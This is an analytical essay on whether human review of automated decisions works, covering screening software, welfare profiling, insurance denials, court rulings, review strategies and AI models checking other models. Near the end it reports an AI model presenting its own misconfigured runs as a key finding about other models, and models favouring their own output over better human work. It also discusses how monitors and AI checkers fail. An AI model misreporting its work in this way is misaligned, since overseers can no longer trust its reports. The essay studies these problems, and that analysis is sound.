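When software replaces one of two readers, the remaining radiologist can still catch cancers the software misses. If the software misses 20% of cancers, the radiologist misses 25%, and their misses are unrelated, only 5% of cancers get past both. Removing the radiologist too would raise that to 20%. In practice, both tend to miss the same faint tumours, so the radiologist catches fewer of the software's misses than this example suggests. But without a radiologist, a cancer the software misses goes undetected until the woman notices a lump or comes to her next screening.

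The evidence for replacing the second radiologist with AI is fairly good. In a Stockholm study of about 55,000 women, reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, two radiologists found 250, and AI alone found 246. In the AI-alone approach, AI did only the first reading, and radiologists still discussed every suspicious case before calling a woman back.

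Google's system produced a similar result on 115,973 old mammograms from British screening services. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, using it as the second reader would have raised detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%. The time saved is less than half because people still have to settle disagreements between the radiologist and the software. When the researchers ran the system at 12 working sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the new images differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset its threshold for suspicion, and noticing such a problem requires people to monitor the system.

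Removing the second reader saves a very different amount of staff time than removing the last reader. The table gives the number of readings by radiologists per 1,000 women. The calculated rows leave out group discussions.

| Arrangement | Readings per 1,000 women | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists for everyone | 2,075 | Measured in MASAI |
| One radiologist for most, two for the riskiest | 1,155 | Measured in MASAI |
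| One radiologist plus AI for everyone | 1,000 | Calculated |
| Nobody for 57%, two radiologists for the rest | 866 | Calculated from PRAIM |
| Nobody for 57%, one radiologist for the rest | 433 | Calculated from PRAIM |

As long as a person has to look at every mammogram, the number of readings per 1,000 mammograms can't fall below 1,000, and MASAI was already close to that. Any growth in screening then requires more reading time, however good the software gets. Even if AI cut the work on every kind of scan by 44%, the saving would be gone in about ten years if complex scans kept growing by 5.9% a year.

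### Software that reports without a radiologist

In September 2026 Vara became the first company to obtain a CE mark for software that closes breast screening cases by itself. The mark allows Vara to sell the software in the EU. Constantin (2026) explains in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the software reports the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate covers only organised screening, so if a woman sees a doctor about a lump, a radiologist still reads her images.

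Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, had already obtained a CE mark in 2022 for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on X-rays from 1,529 Danish hospital patients. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports had caught 72.3%. But it also flagged many normal ones, and would have cleared only 7.8% of all the X-rays. Most of these patients had something abnormal on their X-ray, whereas Vara says that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal. Autonomous software could therefore clear a far larger share of scans in screening than on a hospital ward.

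American companies are mostly pursuing AI that drafts reports for a radiologist to sign. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports a "breakthrough" designation, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own drafting software in a November 2026 press release. The designation speeds up the regulator's review but isn't permission to sell. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Jonathan Huang and colleagues (2025) found that AI drafts cut the average time radiologists took to document an X-ray from 189 seconds to 160, with no measurable loss of quality.

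A CE mark doesn't oblige a screening programme to use the software in this way. Eisemann and colleagues describe a binding German guideline under which two radiologists read each mammogram, so the programme would presumably have to change its rules first. American rules require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram. The AI Act is less of an obstacle, at least on the lenient reading of Article 14.

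### Should regulators allow more of it?

Fredrik Strand, the senior author of the Stockholm study, told AuntMinnie in 2023 that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads" in breast screening. Gommers was more cautious. In comments reported by AJMC, an American medical journal, she said MASAI's results might justify using AI to relieve radiologists, but the trial's method still needs at least one radiologist for each mammogram. The two main American radiology societies told the FDA in 2020 that autonomous AI wasn't ready for patients without much stricter testing and monitoring.

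The main argument for removing the last reader is that the reader finds so little. At PRAIM's average of 39 seconds per reading, two readings of each mammogram labelled normal in the AI group would take about 3,360 hours. Radiologists found 20 cancers in those mammograms, or one for every 168 hours of reading. In the other mammograms, they found one for about every 2.4 hours. They also called back 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had labelled normal, about 95 for each of the 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and radiologists would have called back 15% fewer women.

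Removing the mammograms labelled normal may also make it easier for radiologists to find cancer in the rest. The share with cancer would rise from about 6 per 1,000 to 14, and people are better at finding things that are less rare.

But that calculation is a simulation, because radiologists read every mammogram in PRAIM. Constantin also points out that Vara's headline study tested a different mode from the one the company can now sell. The count of 20 cancers leaves out any that the software and both radiologists missed. And a health service with enough radiologists might gladly spend 168 hours of their work on one early cancer. The argument for letting the software work alone is much stronger in a country that is short of radiologists, so the safety standard could end up depending on the shortage.

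According to Constantin, Vara credits its certification less to the AI model than to the safety system around it. Such monitoring has to replace a check that radiologists' routine reading used to provide. When two radiologists read every mammogram, their disagreements with the software soon reveal an update that starts missing one type of tumour. If nobody reads the mammograms the software clears, the first sign may be a rise in interval cancers two years later. A programme could have radiologists read a random sample of those mammograms, but with about two known cancers per 10,000 labelled normal, a sample of 10,000 would contain too few cancers to show whether the software had got worse.

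More than half of the heads of British radiology departments worry that outsourcing scans reduces training opportunities. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that this may be because the simpler scans are sent elsewhere, and adds that the harder ones left behind may tire the consultants who read them. Software that clears the easy cases would have the same effects on a larger scale. Radiologists learn what a normal breast looks like by seeing thousands of them, and someone who has seen mostly suspicious ones may be a poor judge of whether the software was right to classify the rest as normal.

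## What follows when oversight exists only on paper?

When a doctor signs every decision but has no time to read the cases, the result is much the same as if software had decided alone, but the signature hides this. A screening programme that lets software clear mammograms by itself is at least open about the fact that no radiologist looked at them. Oversight usually becomes nominal gradually, as the number of cases grows, the time for each one shrinks, agreeing with the machine becomes normal, and anyone who disagrees has to justify it.

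### How Polish counsellors came to agree with the software

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups by "employment potential". About a third fell into the lowest group, which lost access to most training and other help. The software only proposed a group, and the counsellor who interviewed the person could change it. Counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

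Many counsellors clearly knew they could change a result, because 49.3% had done it at least once. But they had very little time. The reform made them profile everyone already registered as well as new arrivals, without extra staff, and in 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. One short-staffed office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, which fills a working day. In 2015, 69% of interviews nationwide took four minutes or less, leaving at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions counsellors had to fill in.

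Counsellors could accept the software's result with no further effort, but to change it they had to type a justification, and an on-screen message warned that the system recorded every change. If each justification took five minutes, a counsellor who saw 60 people a day and changed one result in ten would lose half an hour a day, enough for four more interviews. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

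The counsellors still had some influence because they decided how to record people's answers. For example, the list of 22 obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor sometimes ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person. That can change the score but doesn't count as an override. Staff could also make sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest group whatever the software calculated, so their discretion didn't always help the people they interviewed.

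The labour ministry had promoted the software as an objective replacement for counsellors' judgement, and it kept the scoring rules secret until a court ruled against it in 2016. Its training materials told counsellors they could change a result when a person's attitude didn't match their answers, so the ministry seems to have viewed the override partly as protection against dishonest claimants, not against faulty software.

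Other institutions eventually stopped the system. According to AlgorithmWatch, Poland's audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use. The government then decided to scrap it by December 2019.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023 the American news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the health insurer Cigna rejected claims. Its system, called PxDx, marked a claim for rejection if the test or procedure wasn't on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's illness. Company doctors then signed off the rejections in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents showed that doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of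 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims.

Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, well under half of one doctor's working time over two months. At five minutes per claim, Cigna would have needed about 94 full-time doctors. Cigna had enough doctors on paper, so a shortage of reviewers doesn't have to show up as unfilled vacancies.

If Cigna had not signed rejections in bulk, it would often have paid the claims. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary rejection, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost about the same, so rejecting them this way saved little. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. At $200 per review, rejecting those claims the ordinary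 way would have cost more than it saved. Real review protected patients partly by making rejections expensive, and they lost that protection when review became nominal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to pay routine claims faster. It also pointed out that these reviews took place after patients had received care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their case, Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors checked the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a rejection. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx was much simpler than modern AI, as was the Polish scoring system, so a reviewer can become a formality even when the machine is only matching codes.

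A doctor could reasonably study one coverage rule and then apply it to 50 identical claims, lowering the average time per claim, but only if the codes contain everything relevant to the decision. Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that revealed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. He appealed and lost because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer who read his medical record decided that it had been necessary.

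Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits. It also removed three of the six patients from the remaining claims, because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx hadn't processed their cases. But the judge let the other three argue that Cigna had broken its promise that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge reasoned that Cigna couldn't keep that promise by having an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that, on the patients' account, doctors spending 1.2 seconds per request couldn't even oversee the system.

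At this stage the judge had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the rejections.

### Staying close to the prediction

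A newer dispute concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the software's estimate. If that is right, employees did look at individual patients but had almost no room to disagree with the software. UnitedHealth says the software is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

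In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let patients' families pursue claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the lawsuit has since forced the company to turn over internal information. He was responding to viral posts about an AI with a "90% error rate". That figure comes from the families' complaint and refers to rejections that were reversed on appeal, so, as with TikTok's reversed decisions, it can't show how often the software is wrong overall.

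### How to tell real oversight from nominal oversight

The override rate combines the reviewer's good corrections and bad ones:

*override rate = error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs changed*

Very different situations can therefore produce the same rate. The table shows three ways to get Poland's 0.58%, using invented error rates and 10,000 decisions.

| Software's errors | Errors the reviewer corrects | Correct results the reviewer spoils | Wrong results at the end |
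|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 0 | 942 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 52 | 1,046 |

Poland was probably far from the first row. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the scoring system used unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model and relied on a formula that its designers had fitted to their own assumptions. Such a system is unlikely to have been right 99.42% of the time.

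People can override software often and still oversee it badly. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites evidence from several parts of the US that judges often rejected software's advice to release defendants before trial and tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Their overrides often made outcomes worse.

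Planting errors in the work people review directly measures how often they catch them. Anthropic used this method to test people supervising its coding agent, and airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener reacts. An employer that plants wrongly rejected applicants needs a fair number of them, because a reviewer who catches 8 out of 10 could plausibly have a true detection rate from 49% to 94%. With 40 out of 50, the range narrows to 67% to 89%.

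Tests with planted errors can still overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. If planted errors are much more common than real errors, reviewers will expect them and look harder than usual. Planted errors may also be too obvious. An employer that plants a recommendation to hire a surgeon with no medical degree learns little about whether its recruiters would notice that the software undervalues applicants who have taken career breaks.

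Review times are much easier to collect, because most systems log them already. They are better evidence of nominal oversight than of real oversight. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who keeps a file open for five minutes may not be reading it. The spread of times is more useful than the average. A careful reviewer should spend longer on complicated cases, so nearly identical times for easy and difficult ones suggest that the reviews are not careful.

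An outcome audit tests the final decisions. An auditor takes a random sample, including cases where the reviewer agreed with the software, and has another expert decide them without seeing the software's output or the first decision. At fifteen minutes each, 300 cases take 75 hours. The sample has to be random rather than drawn from appeals, which come only from people who suspect a mistake and have the energy to contest it. The audit also needs a reasonably clear right answer, which is easier to find for a blood test than for a job applicant. If the auditor records what the software alone would have decided, the comparison also shows whether the reviewer improved the results.

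No single measure is enough, but together they are hard to fake. A low override rate is much more reassuring if the same reviewers catch most planted errors and an audit finds few mistakes. An organisation that reports only its override rate, or only the number of people it has appointed, hasn't shown that its oversight works.

### False confidence

A reviewer who catches nothing leaves the software's errors uncorrected. The belief that someone is catching them can do further damage, because an organisation may then use software it would otherwise reject.

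Suppose a bank is choosing between two systems for assessing loans. The cheaper one gets 2% of decisions wrong and the other gets 1% wrong. The bank buys the cheaper one because it expects its reviewers to catch 90% of the errors, which would leave 0.2% of decisions wrong. If the reviewers catch only 10%, 1.8% of decisions are wrong. The bank's customers would have been better off with the more accurate system and no reviewers.

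Regulators can make the same mistake. If they allow a system because a person checks its output, their decision is justified only to the extent that the checking works. The bank may not discover its error for years, because its records will show that a qualified employee approved every loan.

### Who gets the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

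In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Rafaela Vasquez, the operator behind the wheel, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

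Vasquez had been looking at a phone and deserved some of the blame. But American accident investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to supervise its operators or prevent them from becoming complacent. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, a decision in which Vasquez had no say.

Something similar could happen to an overseer under the AI Act. A recruiter with 3,400 open applications may be named on a discriminatory rejection, while the manager who set the workload is not named in the file. This risk gives reviewers a reason to protect themselves, and in Poland the safest way to do that was to agree with the computer. Employees can blame the software for a bad result if they followed it, but they have to defend the decision alone if they overruled it.

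### When does a signature make a decision human?

Nominal oversight also creates a legal risk, because courts may treat a decision as automated even when a person was involved. The leading European case is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit-scoring company. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

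Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions. The dispute over SCHUFA's credit scores was about whether a score is a decision or only preparation for one. According to a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the scores automatically.

The CJEU held that a credit score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. If the score counted only as preparation, companies could avoid Article 22, which covers automated decisions, by splitting the work between them. SCHUFA would escape the rule, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also said that Article 22 prohibits automated decisions, apart from its exceptions, even if nobody complains.

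This means that how often overseers follow the software can be legal evidence. If a bank's staff refuse almost everyone with a low score, the score may still fall under Article 22 even though staff sign the decisions. But the judgment doesn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Its reasoning about gaps in protection also concerned a company that sold scores to others, so an employer that runs its own ranking software could argue that its situation is different.

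Other courts have examined the human's role more directly. Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic. Within two weeks of the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to software that, like Poland's, estimated unemployed people's job prospects. It sent the case back to a lower court because the outcome depended on how heavily counsellors relied on the software's estimates.

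In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet, that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. If an employer's human review turns out to be a formality, the employer may therefore owe explanations to thousands of people. It will also have needed a legal basis for automating the decision.

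### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed that people keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do any of the kinds of oversight these documents call for. The rules then make it acceptable to use flawed software, because officials can answer every objection by pointing to the person who has the final say.

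The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to consider software's predictions of reoffending when sentencing. Both courts relied on the judges' freedom to decide how much weight to give the predictions. The Wisconsin court also acknowledged that the software was imperfect.

This shows that officials use human discretion to justify such software, but not that they would have rejected the software without it. A government that wants to save money might use the same program with nobody checking it, and then people would lose even the occasional correction. Reviewers also don't always fail. Green mentions a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. Green argues that agencies should have to prove that their form of oversight works before they rely on it, and doesn't want to hand decisions over to machines.

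*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises the phrase "human in the loop". An organisation can use the phrase to make a system sound safer without saying what the person does, much as a company can make a product sound greener than it is. The word "loop" comes partly from control engineering, where a machine's sensors send information to a controller, which sends back instructions. But being "kept in the loop" by a colleague only means being informed. The phrase can therefore suggest that a person controls a system when they only receive information about it.

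Wilson and colleagues propose asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. They call the arrangement humanwashing if the person has no evident effect. Their paper is a short argument about language and doesn't measure how common the practice is. The phrase "human in the loop" can still be useful if it is defined strictly, for example to mean that no decision takes effect until a person has acted. But Cigna's doctors were in the loop even by that definition, so meeting it doesn't establish that anyone read the claims.

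### Is an imperfect reviewer better than none?

One can reply to both critiques that a reviewer does more than catch errors. A person can hear an appeal, treat someone as an individual and answer for the decision. A reviewer can offer these benefits without being more accurate than the machine, and a system with no people in it cannot offer them.

The best evidence is on appeals. When the US Congress began examining PxDx, ProPublica reported figures for a different part of Cigna's business, its Medicare Advantage plans, which mostly cover older people. Patients in these plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and won about 80% of those appeals. For every 100 refusals, that means roughly 20 appeals and 16 reversals. If even a fifth of the other 80 refusals were wrong, another 16 mistakes would stand because nobody appealed. For PxDx, Cigna expected only 5%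 of patients to appeal.

Appeals help the people who make them, but they can't replace checking the original decisions. They also don't justify a nominal reviewer, since van Terheyden could have appealed just as easily against a letter from a computer. He needed somebody at the end of the process who would read the record. The Polish system had a person at the beginning but allowed no appeal against the result.

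The argument from dignity is weaker when the contact isn't real. Van Terheyden objected to being second-guessed by a doctor "with no knowledge of me". In Poland, some people didn't realise that the counsellor was profiling them. But even a short conversation can help. One experienced counsellor regularly explained the confusing questions in plainer words, which an online form would have done only if its designers had foreseen the confusion.

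A named person can answer for a decision only if they were able to change it. Otherwise, naming them mainly gives people someone to blame. Yet requiring a named person can be valuable even when a company ignores the requirement. The judge dismissed the patients' claim for benefits but let them challenge how Cigna had made its decisions, because Cigna had promised a decision by a medical director and California law required one by a licensed professional. Without that promise and that law, the patients would have had much less to sue over. This is probably the best answer to Green, since a rule that fails to produce real oversight can still let people take the company to court. Specific rules work better for this, because a court can more easily decide whether a doctor made a decision than whether oversight was "appropriate and proportionate".

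## What can be done if reviewers are too few?

An organisation with too few reviewers will usually catch more errors by having them read some decisions properly than by having them glance at every one. Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions, 2,000 of them wrong, and the organisation has 833 hours of reviewer time. If the reviewers read every decision, they have 30 seconds for each. If they catch 20% of the errors at that speed, they correct 400.

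The organisation could instead rank the decisions by risk and have people read only the riskiest tenth. The same 833 hours then allow five minutes per decision. If that tenth contains 60% of the errors and the detection rate rises to 80%, the reviewers correct 960 errors. Both percentages are assumptions, but a higher detection rate is plausible because the reviewers have ten times as long for each decision, and errors are easier to notice when 12% of the decisions they read are wrong instead of 2%.

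The ranking doesn't have to be very good, because selective review works better than reading everything as long as the tenth of cases ranked riskiest contains more than a quarter of the errors. Sweden's MASAI trial used a similar ranking, but only to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

A sensible ranking of decisions for review takes into account both how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents would "slow to a crawl" if people had to review everything they did, so people should review only critical decisions and worry less about basic tasks such as sending an email. But an email can invite someone to lunch or fire them, so sorting actions by type isn't enough.

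*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) has a better criterion: hold an action for a person's approval if it is irreversible or has a high impact. The agent can meanwhile continue work that doesn't depend on the held action. For example, an agent that has drafted a dismissal letter has to wait for approval before it closes the employee's accounts, but it can still update the holiday calendar for everyone else. Letting the agent continue matters for staffing because a company will soon want fewer approvals if each one stops its whole process.

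### When the ranking is wrong

In the example, nobody sees the 800 errors that fall outside the riskiest tenth. If the ranking were no better than chance, that tenth would contain only 200 errors and the reviewers would correct 160, far fewer than the 400 they would have caught by glancing at everything. The organisation might take the low number of corrections as a sign that its software was good.

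Rankings often rely on the software's own confidence, so they miss errors made with high confidence. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 errors are rejections of good applicants who took career breaks, all made with high confidence. The tenth of cases ranked riskiest could still contain 60% of all errors but none of these 300. If the organisation trains its ranking on past corrections, the problem gets worse, because nobody has ever corrected such a case, so the ranking will rate them as low-risk.

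The usual remedy is to review a random sample of low-risk cases. The organisation could replace the 1,000 lowest-ranked cases in the reviewers' pile with 1,000 random ones from the other 90,000. It would lose at most about 96 corrections. The random cases would contain about nine errors if the ranking worked as expected and about 20 if it were no better than chance. That difference is large enough to reveal a ranking that has failed completely, but the sample is too small to reveal the problem with career breaks, which would account for only about three of the errors.

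### Which laws rule out sampling?

Some laws require a person to make or check every decision of a certain kind, however low the risk. California's rule on refusals of care, the Platform Work Directive's rule on suspended accounts and the AI Act's two-person rule are examples.

The GDPR also limits sampling in many cases. If reviewers read 10,000 decisions out of 100,000, the other 90,000 are solely automated. If those decisions are significant enough for Article 22 to apply, the organisation needs one of the article's exceptions, such as explicit consent. The AI Act's general oversight duty leaves more room for sampling, at least on the lenient reading.

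The rules on healthcare and platform work apply when a decision goes against someone, so a Californian insurer can let software approve treatment and reserve its doctors for refusals. Legislators have in effect ranked decisions crudely by risk, based on who gets hurt. This ranking doesn't protect anyone from a harmful approval, such as an operation the patient didn't need.

### AI that checks AI

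An organisation can also use a second AI model to decide which cases people should read. The first model makes a decision and gives its reasons. The second gets the same file and rules, preferably without the first model's answer, and decides the case again. If the two agree, the decision goes through; otherwise, a reviewer gets the file with both sets of reasons.

Suppose the second model's output differs from 80% of the 2,000 wrong decisions and 5% of the 98,000 correct ones. Reviewers then get 6,500 cases, which take about 542 hours at five minutes each. If they detect 80% of the errors in those cases, they correct 1,280, more than in the earlier example and in less time.

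The best evidence for AI checkers is probably Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, in which an automatic checker stopped far more of the planted commands than human testers did. But those commands were clearly dangerous, and it usually isn't clear when a job application has been wrongly rejected.

A checker is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. A 2025 study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, cited in Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions. The tendency persisted between models from different companies and of different sizes. If each question had three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. But the right baseline is hard to choose, and Jo and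 colleagues (2026) caution that any measure of "excess" agreement depends on it.

The problem is worse for yes-or-no decisions, because two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. If the second model in the example missed half of the first one's errors instead of a fifth, 1,000 errors would go unflagged. Reviewers would correct 800, fewer than with the plain risk ranking.

Auditors may be able to test whether a checker is independent at all. Bauer describes work by Wu and colleagues (2025), who sorted 58 models into families with 94% accuracy from their responses to random changes in their input. An auditor could use this method to expose a company whose "independent" checker is the same model under another name. Passing the test would be only weak evidence of independence, because Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share mistakes too.

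Models also have trouble comparing other work with their own. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its staff's daily work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. An AI checker with a similar bias may favour another model's output over a human reviewer's correction. Organisations should therefore be wary of letting a checker reopen a human override.

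*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A checker would have had to look at the settings to find the mistake, because the result seemed plausible in the write-up.

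The same tests support limited use of AI checkers. Models did better at clearly defined tasks than at ones that required judgement, and Epoch now partly automates its basic charts because one model usually gets them right at the first attempt. A checker is probably more reliable at comparing the dates in a CV with those in the software's summary than at deciding who would be the best colleague.

### Does an AI checker count as human oversight?

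Article 14 of the AI Act requires that "natural persons" can oversee a high-risk system, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons. An AI checker is not a natural person, so it can be a tool for the overseer but can't be the overseer.

How much the overseer can rely on that tool depends on how authorities read the Act. Bauer reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that a human be present. On that view, an employer could comply if a trained recruiter reads the flagged cases, sometimes samples the others, and can stop both models. On the strict reading, that isn't enough, because nobody saw most of the outputs that the checker cleared. Under either reading, the employer still needs the recruiter, who now has to understand two AI systems instead of one.

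The arrangement also increases the risk of unfair blame. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", an idea close to Elish's "moral crumple zone". In the example with 6,500 flagged cases, the recruiter would be answerable for 93,500 decisions that the checker never showed to anyone.

### Where proof can replace reviewers

In mathematics, checking now needs few people. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge had found with the company's AI, Claude, was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, according to their *Lean verification of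 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

At ten lines a minute, one person would need about 28,000 hours to read those lines, or nearly 18 years of full-time work. People still have to check that the theorem at the top is the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier, and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. A few specialists can do this, and a longer proof adds little to their work.

Even in mathematics, computer checking covers only part of the output. When OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, about 45% came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean. That left roughly 400 for people to read.

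Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true. Bauer's paper on contracts that penalise poor oversight contains 17 theorems that Lean has checked, but no program can settle the argument's assumption that courts will recognise a company's ability to provide real human oversight as an interest worth protecting. Bauer knows of no judgment that has done so.

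Hiring depends almost entirely on questions that a program can't settle. Employers have no exact definition of a good applicant, and they never learn how the people they rejected would have done the job. Two competent recruiters can disagree about the same CV without either having made a demonstrable mistake.

Welfare is a mixed case because some of its rules are exact. A program could prove that a payment follows from the claimant's recorded age, address and income, but not that the records are right or that the rule is lawful. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and demanded money back from those who seemed to have earned too much while claiming benefits. Even when the arithmetic was correct, the debts could be wrong, because many people had worked for only part of the year. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this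 way was unlawful.

### Limiting the number of cases

If reviewers can't keep up, the organisation can also accept fewer cases. Researchers have been trying this since AI made papers much easier to write. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators. Its monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

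On 1 October arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two new papers a month while it improves its moderation. In May it had announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain references invented by AI. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the ban might be impossible to police at scale. The cap is much easier to enforce because software can count submissions, but a person has to confirm that a reference is fake.

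Total submissions haven't fallen under the cap so far. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Growth had averaged just under 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the policy, and submissions might have risen even more without it. The science blogger telescoper (2026) had pointed out a way round the cap. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so five colleagues who take turns submitting can still post ten papers a month.

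STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has limited the number of submissions and made submitting more demanding. For the 2027 conference, each author may appear on at most five submissions. The papers are public and carry their authors' names, and an author has to explain each one in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them, so they may be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers.

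The two previous STOC conferences had about 800 submissions each. STOC expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without the new rules, and its public list contains 1,665 submissions. If three people read each paper and the 99 members of the programme committee did all the reading, each member would have about 50 papers, up from 24. Outside reviewers will take some of that work, and STOC lets reviewers use AI if the authors consent, although people remain responsible for every review and decision.

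Watching each video once would take nearly 700 hours. The videos may still be worth that time if they discourage people who can't explain their papers from submitting them, but the number of submissions doesn't show how many people decided not to submit.

STOC may also have contributed to arXiv's record month by requiring authors to submit every paper to arXiv before its 2 November deadline. arXiv's total rose by 1,789 from September to October, not much more than the number of papers on STOC's list. Many of those authors would have used arXiv anyway, perhaps in another month, so it's impossible to say how much of the rise STOC caused.

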